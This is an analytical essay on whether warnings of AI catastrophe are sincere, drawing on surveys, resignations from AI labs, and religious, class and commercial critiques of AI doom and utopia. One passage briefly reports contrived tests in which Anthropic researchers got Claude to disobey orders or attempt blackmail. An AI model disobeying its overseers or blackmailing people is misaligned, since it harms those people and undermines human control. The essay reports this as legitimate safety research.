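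The argument depends on many speculative premises about ethics, simulated minds and threats from a being that doesn't exist yet. Some members recognized it at the time as a version of Pascal's wager, or of what they had heard in Sunday school. By Levy's first sign, readers who accepted it would seem to be playing. But if Yudkowsky was right about the damage, some of them were badly frightened. People can be both credulous and sincere, so showing that believers in AI doom have low standards of evidence isn't enough to show that they are pretending.

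The first sign is harder to apply to fear of AI doom in general, since nobody can observe a superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from 89 people who attended a public lecture at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent afterwards, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Their confidence in their first estimates averaged only 2.72 on a five-point scale. The respondents were volunteers at an event about AI risk, so the results can't be generalized to the public. Still, someone who gives even odds of catastrophe, isn't very sure of that, and raises the figure after a lecture has an opinion rather than a settled expectation. Holding such an opinion seems more common than make-believe, and it would also lead to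 little change in behavior.

### Grief, anxiety and overwork

A few people who expect AI catastrophe describe grieving over it. Ruby, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), compares expecting AI doom to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that the patient is oneself and everyone else. Ruby once hoped that technology would let people live for thousands of years, and said so in a wedding speech. The essay describes the grief of becoming a parent while doubting that the child will live to be a teenager. Ruby's wife wrote to their infant daughter that they might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to offer "a good childhood".

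Ruby advises people to accept their feelings without accepting the situation. They should make room for dread and grief, since struggling against these feelings makes them worse, and then get on with good meals, friends and useful work. Ruby reports "a calm in this", which sounds like the calm that Velcro City mocked. But Ruby reached it after much distress, and rejects seeking it through more pleasant beliefs or by trying not to think about doom. Someone who saw Ruby only in company might well conclude that the fear was a pose.

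The essay also gives the comfort claim some support. Ruby admits feeling a pull towards raising p(doom), because uncertainty is harder to bear than a settled expectation and bad news hurts less when one has already given up hope. Readers also challenged high estimates. One asked how anybody could justify more than 80 percent for an event that has never happened, with no physical law or expert consensus to go on. Others argued about whether 99 percent was defensible, and Ruby settled on 90 to 95. People who are merely enjoying a story don't usually debate its probability like this, although people can debate a probability carefully and still be wrong.

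One commenter on Ruby's essay described months of panic attacks after an illness coincided with a run of AI news. Such accounts show that some people really are afraid, so the charge of insincerity can't be true of everyone. They don't show how many people are afraid, because those who feel little fear have little reason to write about it.

Surveys of people in the field provide slightly better evidence. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, interviewed Spencer Greenberg about a survey of people working on neglected global problems, including AI, other existential risks and animal welfare. Between 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) gives figures for a sample of 80. The most common complaint was difficulty switching off from work (68 percent), followed by impostor syndrome (60),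 burnout (59), guilt (56) and anxiety or worry (54). Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29) or fear of death (22). The median person reported six problems, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical disorder.

People under this much strain don't seem comfortable, but much of the strain may have nothing to do with fear of an AI catastrophe. A commenter compared the figures with surveys of young academics, who also work long hours in competitive fields they care about. In *Nature*'s survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than in Greenberg's sample. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work when the causes are ordinary. Another commenter replied that people in AI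 safety are just as anxious as academics even though their field is better funded, so the subject itself must be distressing them.

Only the 22 percent who feared death described something close to the fear that critics say is missing, and some of them may work on animal welfare rather than AI. Guilt and the inability to stop working are harder to classify. People who think a great deal depends on them might feel both, and someone who believed none of it would have less reason to feel guilty about taking a weekend off.

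Two other accounts from the field are less exact. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, describes patterns among clients in the field that go well beyond gloom about the future, but therapists mostly see people who are struggling. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* draws on 35 interviews of about an hour each, followed by a survey. The interviews revealed 15 kinds of barriers to useful work and two fairly common symptoms of mental ill health. Here too, it is hard to separate fear of AI from the difficulties of working in a small and competitive profession.

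### An escape into dread

In late 2022, Valentine made a version of the escapism critique from inside the community, in a LessWrong post titled "Here's the Exit." He had worried intensely about AI in 2015 and 2016, and it ended in a breakdown and him coming close to suicide. He remembered the experience as often thrilling. Even how to deal with garbage at a workshop had seemed to affect whether humanity would survive.

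Valentine compares the worry to an addiction. In his account, a person has some inner pain that feels intolerable. Thinking hard about AI distracts from the pain without addressing its cause, so the person does it again whenever the pain returns, and the habit, driven by the body's fight-or-flight response, grows stronger. As a rule for spotting this, he says that someone whose heart is racing over a danger isn't perceiving the situation accurately unless survival depends on what they do in the next few minutes. His remedy is to "get sober" by paying attention to the body, a little at a time, until the underlying fear is bearable. He says he isn't denying the risk and that the arguments for it may be perfectly correct.

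Valentine thinks people feel terror but are mistaken about where it comes from, whereas the Velcro City blogger thought they were performing a fear they didn't feel. If Valentine is right, absorption in AI doom can be an escape even when it is thoroughly unpleasant, much as drinking can be. One weakness of his theory is that surveys that find anxious people are neither evidence for it nor evidence against it.

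Some of Valentine's readers recognized themselves in his description. One had spent a lot of time brooding over AI strategy as a form of escapism, and said that learning to stop had been an important step towards making progress on the actual problem. Another said the doom game was fun and good for motivation. Others said that their inner lives were nothing like this and that they still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. Several readers accused Valentine of generalizing from his own case.

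A more damaging complaint was that his argument could be turned on anything anyone cares about. Someone could say that a Red Sox fan is addicted to suffering too, and dismiss the fan's objections as part of the addiction. Valentine more or less invited this complaint by writing that the need for an answer to the question about real AI risk came from the addiction itself. If disagreement counts as a symptom, people have no way to find out that the theory is wrong about them. One reader asked what would distinguish people who are in the game from people who aren't, and suggested drawing up a dozen indicators that could be counted across a population. Such a list would make the theory much better, but nobody in the exchange produced one.

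Another reader objected to the rule about minutes with the example of a person locked in a room with no water and a five-digit combination lock. Trying every combination at one per second takes nearly 28 hours, so survival doesn't depend on the next few minutes, but the person had better start now. A defender of the post replied that the urgency is real but panic is still useless, because it doesn't help anyone turn a dial. This seems right, and it also means that panic is a poor measure of how seriously someone takes a slow danger, so its absence in Brennan's interviewees is weak evidence of disbelief.

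In 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* put a related suspicion in a form that is easier to check. It repeats a friend's comparison of talk about the AI threat to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. It guesses that by 2028 people will be saying that the timelines turned out a little longer but that human-level AI is just around the corner. If they do, that will count against the forecasts, but it will be weaker evidence about whether the forecasters believed them, since Levy's own examples include devotees who were sincere and wrong.

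### What have they given up?

The more sacrifice an action requires, the better evidence it is of belief. Signing an open letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, requires so little that it is hardly evidence either way, except perhaps for people whose employers would prefer that they not sign.

Working in AI safety is a bigger sacrifice, though how big depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Senior staff may be as comfortable as Velcro City suggests, but junior positions look less secure. A commenter under *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* collected figures on the field's many short fellowships, which often last between nine weeks and five months and lead to another round of applications. In one group of 18 former fellows from MATS, a research training program, about 17 percent were unemployed five months after their funding extension. People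 who want comfort could do better elsewhere, but a young person may accept insecure work because it's interesting, or because friends do it, without expecting the world to end.

Some people who expect AI catastrophe have changed how they spend money. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, Joshua Clymer, a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who had written a story about how AI might take over in two years, discusses his decision to buy a bio shelter for his family. The purchase is good evidence that he takes catastrophe seriously. It also fits Aldiss's idea of a cozy catastrophe, because a shelter is useful only in a disaster that some people survive.

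Others have left prominent jobs, and the commentator Andrew Doyle lists several. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023. Jan Leike, who led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026, declared the world to be in peril and said he meant to take a degree in poetry. They gave up different amounts by leaving. Hinton was 75 and no longer had a career to build, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival company. Sharma's plan is ambiguous evidence. A critic could say that nobody who thought the world was in peril would leave to study poetry, but a person might also choose to study poetry because they think there is little time left.

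Giving up money is clearer evidence of belief. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Someone who professed AI doom for the money would have stayed until the equity vested. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. A hunger strike is painful, dangerous and unpaid, so it clearly passes the blogger's test that frightened people will do uncomfortable things.

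These cases show that some people sincerely expect AI catastrophe. They can't show what is typical, because reporters write about the person who stops eating and not about the many who sign a statement and carry on as usual. Brennan's interviewees were also selected, so they can't show it either. Levy makes a similar point about the Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in the 1840s. Thousands were associated with the movement, but there are only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of people abandoning their businesses. A movement can include a few people who make large sacrifices and many who mostly enjoy the talk.

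Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, reports that some AI researchers think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone, and are building it anyway. This is the best evidence for the claim that the fear is insincere, since they are helping to cause what they say they fear, but it isn't conclusive. A reader of "Here's the Exit" suggested that during the Second World War the people most afraid of nuclear weapons might also have been the most anxious to build them, because both attitudes follow from thinking that the weapons would work. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and expects a rival to build the system regardless, can hold the belief and keep the job, whether or not that is a good reason to keep it.

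It is hard to infer what people believe from any single act, including the decision whether to have children. Levy treats climate scientists' decisions not to have children as a sign that they mean what they say. Singler found someone on Twitter who had decided not to have children because of Roko's Basilisk, which is a much worse reason. But Ruby, who thinks doom is about 90 percent likely, had a daughter.

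### Why might believers be calm?

One explanation is that they don't fully believe it. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan that they feel has less than a 70 percent chance of success. Ruby therefore worries that people who give their own efforts a 3 percent chance privately treat it as much higher. If so, they may believe in the danger but stay cheerful because they overrate their chance of preventing it. Feelings can also be more pessimistic than estimates. Ruby's considered estimate leaves some room for survival, but nine-to-one odds against it feel like certain doom.

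Habituation could also explain the calm, but then calm people should once have been frightened. One reader of "Here's the Exit" had worried for years about nuclear war and environmental collapse, before AI seemed worth taking seriously, and slowly came to see an ordinary fear of death underneath. Those years of worry are consistent with habituation, but the reader described accepting mortality, as Brennan's interviewees did. Habituation and acceptance lead to different predictions about someone new to fears of both death and AI catastrophe. The person who had panic attacks after reading news like Ruby's had, at 35, never really expected to die, and the illness and the AI news came at the same time. Gray, by contrast, already had multiple sclerosis. Two cases are very weak evidence, but they fit the idea that it helps to have dealt with death beforehand.

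Uncertainty about dates probably explains more of the public's calm than of the insiders'. Someone like the average listener at Harvard, who gives even odds with middling confidence and no particular year, has nothing definite to fear, whereas Brennan's subjects expect superintelligence soon.

The remaining explanation is that there is often nothing dramatic to do. A commenter under Ozy's announcement found it odd that people who say they have no control over AI spend all their working hours trying to prevent disaster. But "no control" may just mean a very small chance of making a difference, which can be worth a career if everyone's lives are at stake. The same commenter suggested that believers might live conventionally because they have no social permission to behave strangely when nobody around them does, because drastic action could do real harm if their predicted dates are wrong, and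 perhaps because, on reflection, "holidays and childcare are the best possible things".

Someone working at a sustainable pace on a small chance of preventing extinction looks from the outside like anyone else with an office job. Something like the blogger's data center meeting could distinguish them. If people who expect AI doom had a similar meeting about the danger they say they fear, and most of them stayed home, their absence would be much stronger evidence against them than their good spirits are.

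## Which social groups tell these stories, and what do they gain?

A sociologist can study warnings of AI doom by looking at who gives them, who listens to and pays those people, and who would lose out if the public worried about something else. This doesn't require knowing whether the people giving the warnings are frightened, because a company can profit from the same warning whether it comes from a sincere professor or a cynical executive.

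Critics who take this approach attribute the warnings to religious inheritance, class and profession, or commercial interest. They often combine these explanations, although some evidence for one is hard to reconcile with another.

### Heaven without God

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same features in popular science books about robots and AI, mainly those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In these books, humans learn slowly, forget quickly and die, but machines will soon surpass them and people will escape death by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers.

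Hardly any of these writers believe in God. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) explains that they give God's role to evolution, which they expect to advance technology ever faster whatever anyone does. Geraci contrasts them with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites when factories installed their first industrial robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Since the Japanese had the same machines but not the apocalyptic expectations, Geraci concludes that a society's religious surroundings affect what people expect of robots. The comparison is suggestive, but the two cultures differ in many other ways, including how eagerly industry promoted robots.

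His theory fits AI utopia much better than AI doom, because Moravec and Kurzweil expect to live forever. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci calls apocalyptic believers "fundamentally optimistic". He says Hollywood's so-called apocalyptic films are really "eschatological", because they show the end of the world and no better world after it. By that definition, the future Yudkowsky and Soares predict isn't apocalyptic either.

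Thelot tries to include the pessimists by listing more features of the typical millenarian story. In that story, the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of suffering follows, humanity's survival comes into question, a higher power intervenes, and utopia begins. In the AI version, our bodies and minds are flawed, and technology is expected to free us from them. People lose their jobs, a superintelligence that doesn't share human values threatens everyone, a brilliant researcher works out how to control it, and an age of abundance follows.

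But Thelot takes the promise and the utopia from the optimists and the threat from the pessimists. Combining the beliefs of two opposing groups can produce a more complete religion than either group holds. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares's story ends with the threat, and the rescue they ask for is an international ban, which is fairly ordinary politics.

Yudkowsky's history is better evidence for Thelot. Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to help bring about the Singularity. Two years earlier, he had written that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He later decided it would probably kill everyone. According to the critic Émile Torres, whom Konstantinou cites, Yudkowsky and Soares still think a safe superintelligence would be desirable one day, perhaps once people have reengineered themselves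 to be more intelligent. So these two have postponed the utopia rather than given it up. We can infer little from this about Hinton or Bengio, who began to warn about AI after decades of building it.

Predictions about AI also differ from religious prophecy because people can check some of the evidence for them. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci observes that no apocalyptic vision has come true so far, which is a reason to doubt the latest ones, but adds that Kurzweil and Moravec point to real technical achievements. People who expected the world to end in the year 1000 had no similar evidence. Thelot, who cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Whether a belief's origin can count against it is a separate question. Geraci concludes, more modestly,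 that the religious pattern deserves public debate because it influences what people fund and build, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

### Affluent prophets

Apocalyptic writers have often been people who felt robbed of power. Geraci quotes the complaint of the faithful in 1 Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, that they had hoped to be the head and have become the tail. The best-known prophets of AI are far from powerless, so it is hard to call them both millenarians and a comfortable elite. Geraci partly answers this by noting that even well-off Jews under Greek and Roman rule felt that something was deeply wrong with the world, and the complaint of Moravec and Kurzweil is about death, which wealth can't prevent. Perhaps people with few other problems think about death more.

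Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar argument in a 2016 New York Times opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about the Singularity from people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while developers were building sexism and racism into systems already in use. She added that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was a machine at the top of the food chain, but that "the threats are here" for people who already face discrimination.

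Crawford doesn't accuse anyone of pretending to fear extinction. She argues that people who don't expect a hiring algorithm to reject them or a police algorithm to watch them may see extinction as the only threat from AI. Her argument explains why such people would put extinction first, whether or not extinction is likely.

Some of them have also benefited professionally. According to Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had between them given talks at the United Nations, written bestselling books, received a 12,000-word profile in the *New Yorker*, and appeared on some very popular podcasts. Bostrom had also founded a research institute at Oxford. These are the usual rewards for a successful public intellectual on any subject. Researchers who study present harms also have salaries, institutes and newspaper columns, and Crawford was working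 for one of the largest technology companies in the world when she wrote her column. We therefore can't tell from professional interest alone which group has its priorities right.

T. J. Demos makes a more recent and more sweeping version of the argument in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* (2026). He treats AI's optimists and pessimists as a matching pair, and contrasts billionaire effective altruists' worry about the distant future with the urgent need to redistribute resources. He also says that right-wing technology magnates rouse the public against imaginary villains, including superintelligence. But his list of villains also includes regulators, whom the investor Peter Thiel associates with the Antichrist. Yudkowsky and Soares want much stricter regulation than exists anywhere today, so Thiel and the "doomers" are opponents on this point.

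### Flashlights in a tent

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a humorous version of the class argument in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk in June 2026, the same month as the Velcro City post.

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Cegłowski distinguishes two ways of judging a strange idea. If people in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years, you can take the inside view and examine their arguments, which may persuade you. Or you can take the outside view, notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that this is a cult. He also argues against superintelligence from the inside, for example by pointing out that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, couldn't persuade a cat to get into a carrier. But he thinks the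 outside view should make us hesitate even if we can't answer the arguments.

From the outside, he sees people whose beliefs make them very important. If trillions of future lives depend on AI, as they believe, then working on AI matters more than working on malaria, war or global warming, and "it's not rational to work on any other problem." He says he heard a similar argument under communism, when the authorities explained that they had to fix the world before daily life could improve. California, where he lived, had the highest poverty rate in the United States, and he saw his rich industry doing nothing for the poor people around it.

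Cegłowski also thinks the belief encourages people to seek power. Bostrom listed six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski says believers in Silicon Valley seem to use the list as a checklist for themselves, which he calls "AI cosplay". His favorite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He compares the believers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who shine flashlights on the tent walls and scare themselves with their own shadows.

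Cegłowski's own opening story weakens his comparison with a cult. In 1945, physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. From the outside, they were brilliant people in a remote compound who were worried about the end of the world. Cegłowski still calls their concern legitimate, because air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen atoms release a lot of energy when they fuse. He thinks the physicists could trust their reassuring answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Since he judges the physicists by their physics, he would have to judge AI researchers by their arguments to show that they resemble a cult.

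He does say that they couldn't do what the physicists did, because AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was fairer in 2016 than it is now. Konstantinou mentions simulations in which Anthropic researchers got the company's Claude system to disobey orders or attempt blackmail. The researchers contrived these situations to see what would happen, and nobody can test a superintelligence yet. But researchers can now test for some of the behavior that people like Bostrom worried about.

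Cegłowski's remark about power has held up better. Altman went on to run OpenAI, so whatever he believes, he responded to the prospect of superintelligence by trying to build it.

### The corporation as monster

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also thinks that technologists fear an AI that resembles them, but he means that it resembles their businesses. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the earth with strawberry fields. It grows exponentially, ignores side effects and destroys everything in its way. Chiang says that every technology startup would like to do the same. He argues that a superintelligence could just as easily spend its time proving theorems that no human could follow, but people in Silicon Valley picture "no-holds-barred capitalism" because they know it best.

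Chiang rejects the idea that the fear is a trick to distract the public from what the companies are doing. If it were, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg would have had every reason to warn the loudest, but he was rather complacent about AI. Chiang writes that the fears are probably genuine, but that they reflect the technologists and not a real threat. He adds that thinking about how to make a superintelligence friendly is more fun than thinking about how to regulate an industry, just as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than mitigating global warming.

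The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that corporations and superintelligences would be alike, since both would pursue one goal and ignore other things people value, but he found it very odd to treat the likeness as evidence that only one of them is real. He showed how easy such resemblances are to find by suggesting that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the funding from the humanities. He also said Chiang had the history wrong. By his account, the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago, and Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers supported it before any Silicon Valley tycoon did.

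Alexander is right that a resemblance doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. His history is less convincing, because even if Silicon Valley didn't invent the idea, at least one of its investors was funding work on it quite early. Konstantinou reports that Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, and that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to two of DeepMind's founders at a party in Thiel's house.

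Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI mainly to describe them. One reader argued that capitalism is itself a large part of AI risk, since companies that put money first are the most likely to build a dangerous system. Similarly, Konstantinou thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI as a greedy Silicon Valley billionaire, but he admits that this may not be unreasonable given who runs the AI companies. If developers train a system to make money above all else, Chiang's comparison between AI and capitalism is a reason to worry about that system.

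Alexander had promised to answer Chiang if Chiang ever argued about superintelligence on its merits. Chiang later did so in the *New Yorker*. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, writes that Chiang examined the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion and found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on whether people in California are projecting.

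Stephen Cave (2020) offers another explanation in *The Problem with Intelligence*. He argues that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fears of superintelligence, and he connects this way of thinking with the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism. If he is right, we might expect the fear to be especially common among people who owe their position to being clever, which would include many academics at Oxford as well as technology executives in Silicon Valley.

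### Cheap warnings and good publicity

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ryan Calo, a law professor who knew many of the signatories, asked why the people who profit from AI were leading the call to worry about it. In an essay that The Wire Science reprinted, he wrote that most of them were probably sincere, but that their companies also benefit in two ways.

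One benefit for AI companies is that a hypothetical threat costs less to address than a present one. Reducing bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use would require a company to spend a lot of money, which its shareholders wouldn't like. Calo expected that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and some donations to friendly laboratories. The other benefit is publicity. If AI is powerful enough to end the human race, any business that doesn't adopt it will presumably fall behind, and any government that regulates it too strictly may lose to China.

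Sometimes people openly use the apocalypse to sell products. The Japan Times quotes Musk as saying at a Tesla Cybertruck event that the apocalypse could come at any moment and that Tesla had "the finest in apocalypse technology."

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna write in *The AI Con*, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Religion News Service reports that they accept that some who signed the 2023 statement were truly worried, but say that others exaggerated the danger, some to attract investment, like Musk and Altman, and some to fund their own research centers, like Malo Bourgon. They also claim that nearly all "doomers" think AI development is a net good. Adam Becker argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity, whether or not they are sincere, serve the same interests as those who predict that it will solve every problem, because both tell the public that the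 technology will have almost unlimited power. Konstantinou reports that Becker calls Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots", and that Gary Marcus, another critic of the AI industry, thinks they are unintentionally advertising its products.

Bender and Hanna's description fits the executives but few of the others. The signatories included academics, a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice, and most such people have no AI company to promote. Bourgon runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, so he needs donors, but the ban on frontier research that Yudkowsky and Soares want would ruin the companies he is supposedly helping. Other people gave up money or position to issue their warnings. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before his equity vested.

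These replies don't refute Becker's claim, which is about the effects of the warnings rather than the motives behind them. But to support it he needs cases in which a warning helped the industry, because showing that the two sides share an assumption isn't enough. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power agree that a reactor contains a great deal of energy, but that doesn't mean the opponents are promoting nuclear power. There is at least one good case, DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, began to take superintelligence seriously after he heard Yudkowsky speak. After an introduction by Yudkowsky in 2010, Thiel invested $2.25 million in the company and became its first major investor. Google later bought it for at least $400 million. Altman has joked that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

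This shows that Yudkowsky's ideas helped create the industry he now wants to stop. But he also made introductions at parties, which helped more directly than frightening people did. It is also much harder to show that a book calling for a ban still attracts investors today, when they can look at AI companies' revenues and working products.

Calo's argument about cost makes a prediction that we can compare with what companies did. If rules against catastrophe are a cheap substitute for rules against present harms, companies should welcome them. Konstantinou says that many of the executives who called for regulation then resisted it when it was on offer, and he gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. They evidently didn't think that such a law would cost them nothing. Calo could reply that signing a sentence is free and obeying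 a law is not, so the same people can happily do the one and fight the other. That seems right, and it supports his view that the statement was cheap. It counts against the stronger view that AI companies want legislators to be afraid of extinction. (How far the warnings have changed laws or funding is another matter.)

### Is it only the comfortable who worry?

Polls by the Pew Research Center, which Konstantinou cites, found that American adults were more likely than AI experts to say they felt more concerned than excited about AI, and that public concern had grown since 2021. These results suggest that fear of AI is not mainly a luxury of the technical elite, since we would then expect experts to be more worried than the public.

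This is useful evidence against the idea that only the rich worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence about AI doom, since someone who fears for their job or dislikes deepfakes would also say they were more concerned than excited. In Billet's survey, far too many respondents expected the end of the world for them to be an elite, but he asked about the end from any cause. The audience at the Harvard lecture did answer a question about AI, but people who go to a talk on AI risk at a rich university are the ones a critic would expect to be worried.

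Neither result refutes Crawford, who was writing about whose voices are loudest. A nurse and a billionaire may be equally worried about extinction, but newspapers are more likely to report the billionaire's opinion. One could check her claim by comparing the people who get quoted, funded and invited to testify with everyone who shares the worry.

Pollsters could test the class explanation more directly by asking people to rank extinction from AI against other dangers and comparing the answers by income, sex and occupation. The ranking matters because people with little money may worry more about everything, including AI. If Crawford is right, affluent people should rank extinction higher than poorer people do, even when they are less anxious overall. Geraci's theory instead predicts that people in Japan will be less inclined to expect an AI apocalypse than Americans of the same income and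 profession.

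## Do promises of an AI utopia excuse people from present problems?

The claim that people take comfort in their predictions about AI is more plausible for those who expect it to cure most diseases and end poverty than for those who expect it to kill them. Critics add that such hopes give people a reason to put off work they could do now.

### What Amodei and Altman promise

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, is the most detailed hopeful forecast by anyone running a large AI company. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

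For biology, he guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Fifty to a hundred years of progress would then take five to ten. He doesn't expect it to go much faster, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore predicts the prevention of nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness, and lifespans of around 150 years. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20 percent a year. He also expects AI to make slowing climate change much cheaper.

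Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is shorter and vaguer. Altman says intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both of them and good governance, people can in theory have anything else. He thinks intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the same phrase about electricity in 1954, but electricity is still metered.

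Amodei and Altman have since moved in different directions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a sequel in which Amodei, still optimistic, sets out the risks to jar his readers. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in July that he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence, for the first time in more than a decade.

Several readers thought Altman was trying to soothe people. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, written by an enthusiast for economic growth, points out that Altman has a stake in AI and that his title suggests a manageable, even mundane change. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. So some people who fear AI themselves accuse the optimists of offering false comfort. Ars Technica's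 *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took Altman's thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That is unfair, since he says that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that the safety problems still need solving, though he spends far more words on the benefits.

### Why give anything up now?

Suppose a town is deciding whether to pay for a flood wall, and an engineer says that in ten years a machine will build one for almost nothing. The town may be right to wait, depending on how likely the machine is to arrive and how much damage the river will do in the meantime.

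Waiting is therefore a poor policy for damage that accumulates or can't be undone. Carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be warming the planet when any future AI is used to address climate change, and a vaccine in 2035 can't help a child who dies of malaria in 2026. Amodei thinks AI can eventually prevent Alzheimer's disease, but that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse.

Amodei and Altman both write things that a reader could use as an excuse to wait, though neither tells readers to do so. Amodei remarks that thousands of American experts are debating how to keep Social Security and Medicare (public pensions and health insurance, mainly for older people) solvent, and that the problem will probably become much easier if his predictions come true. A legislator who doesn't want to raise taxes might use that as a reason to delay. Altman says that as jobs vanish, the world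 will get rich so quickly that people can consider policies they never could before. Even then, people may lose their jobs well before any new policy helps them.

### Schmidt's bet

Critics' most direct example is a remark by Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. On October 1, 2024, he spoke at an energy conference held by a think tank that he funds, according to the newsletter Disconnect. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that he listed some ways to reduce the power problem, including better battery materials and smaller losses in power lines, then said AI's "enormous needs" would swamp them all. He expected companies to become more efficient to avoid large bills, but didn't think conservation would be enough.

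The interviewer asked whether the world could meet both its climate goals and AI's demand for energy. Schmidt replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people aren't organized to do it, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* took him to mean that AI should come before the climate.

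His argument depends on both his pessimism about politics and his optimism about machines. The pessimism supports less than he wants it to. A world that narrowly misses its climate goals will be cooler than one that misses them by a lot, so expecting to miss them is no reason to stop cutting emissions.

Someone could defend Schmidt's bet with rough numbers, though he didn't offer odds or a tonnage himself. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centers would emit 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about three times as much as without generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video). Generative AI would then account for roughly 1.7 billion tons. If it had a one in ten chance of solving the climate problem, success would need to save about 17 billion tons for the bet to break even on average. That is less than half of what the world emits in a year.

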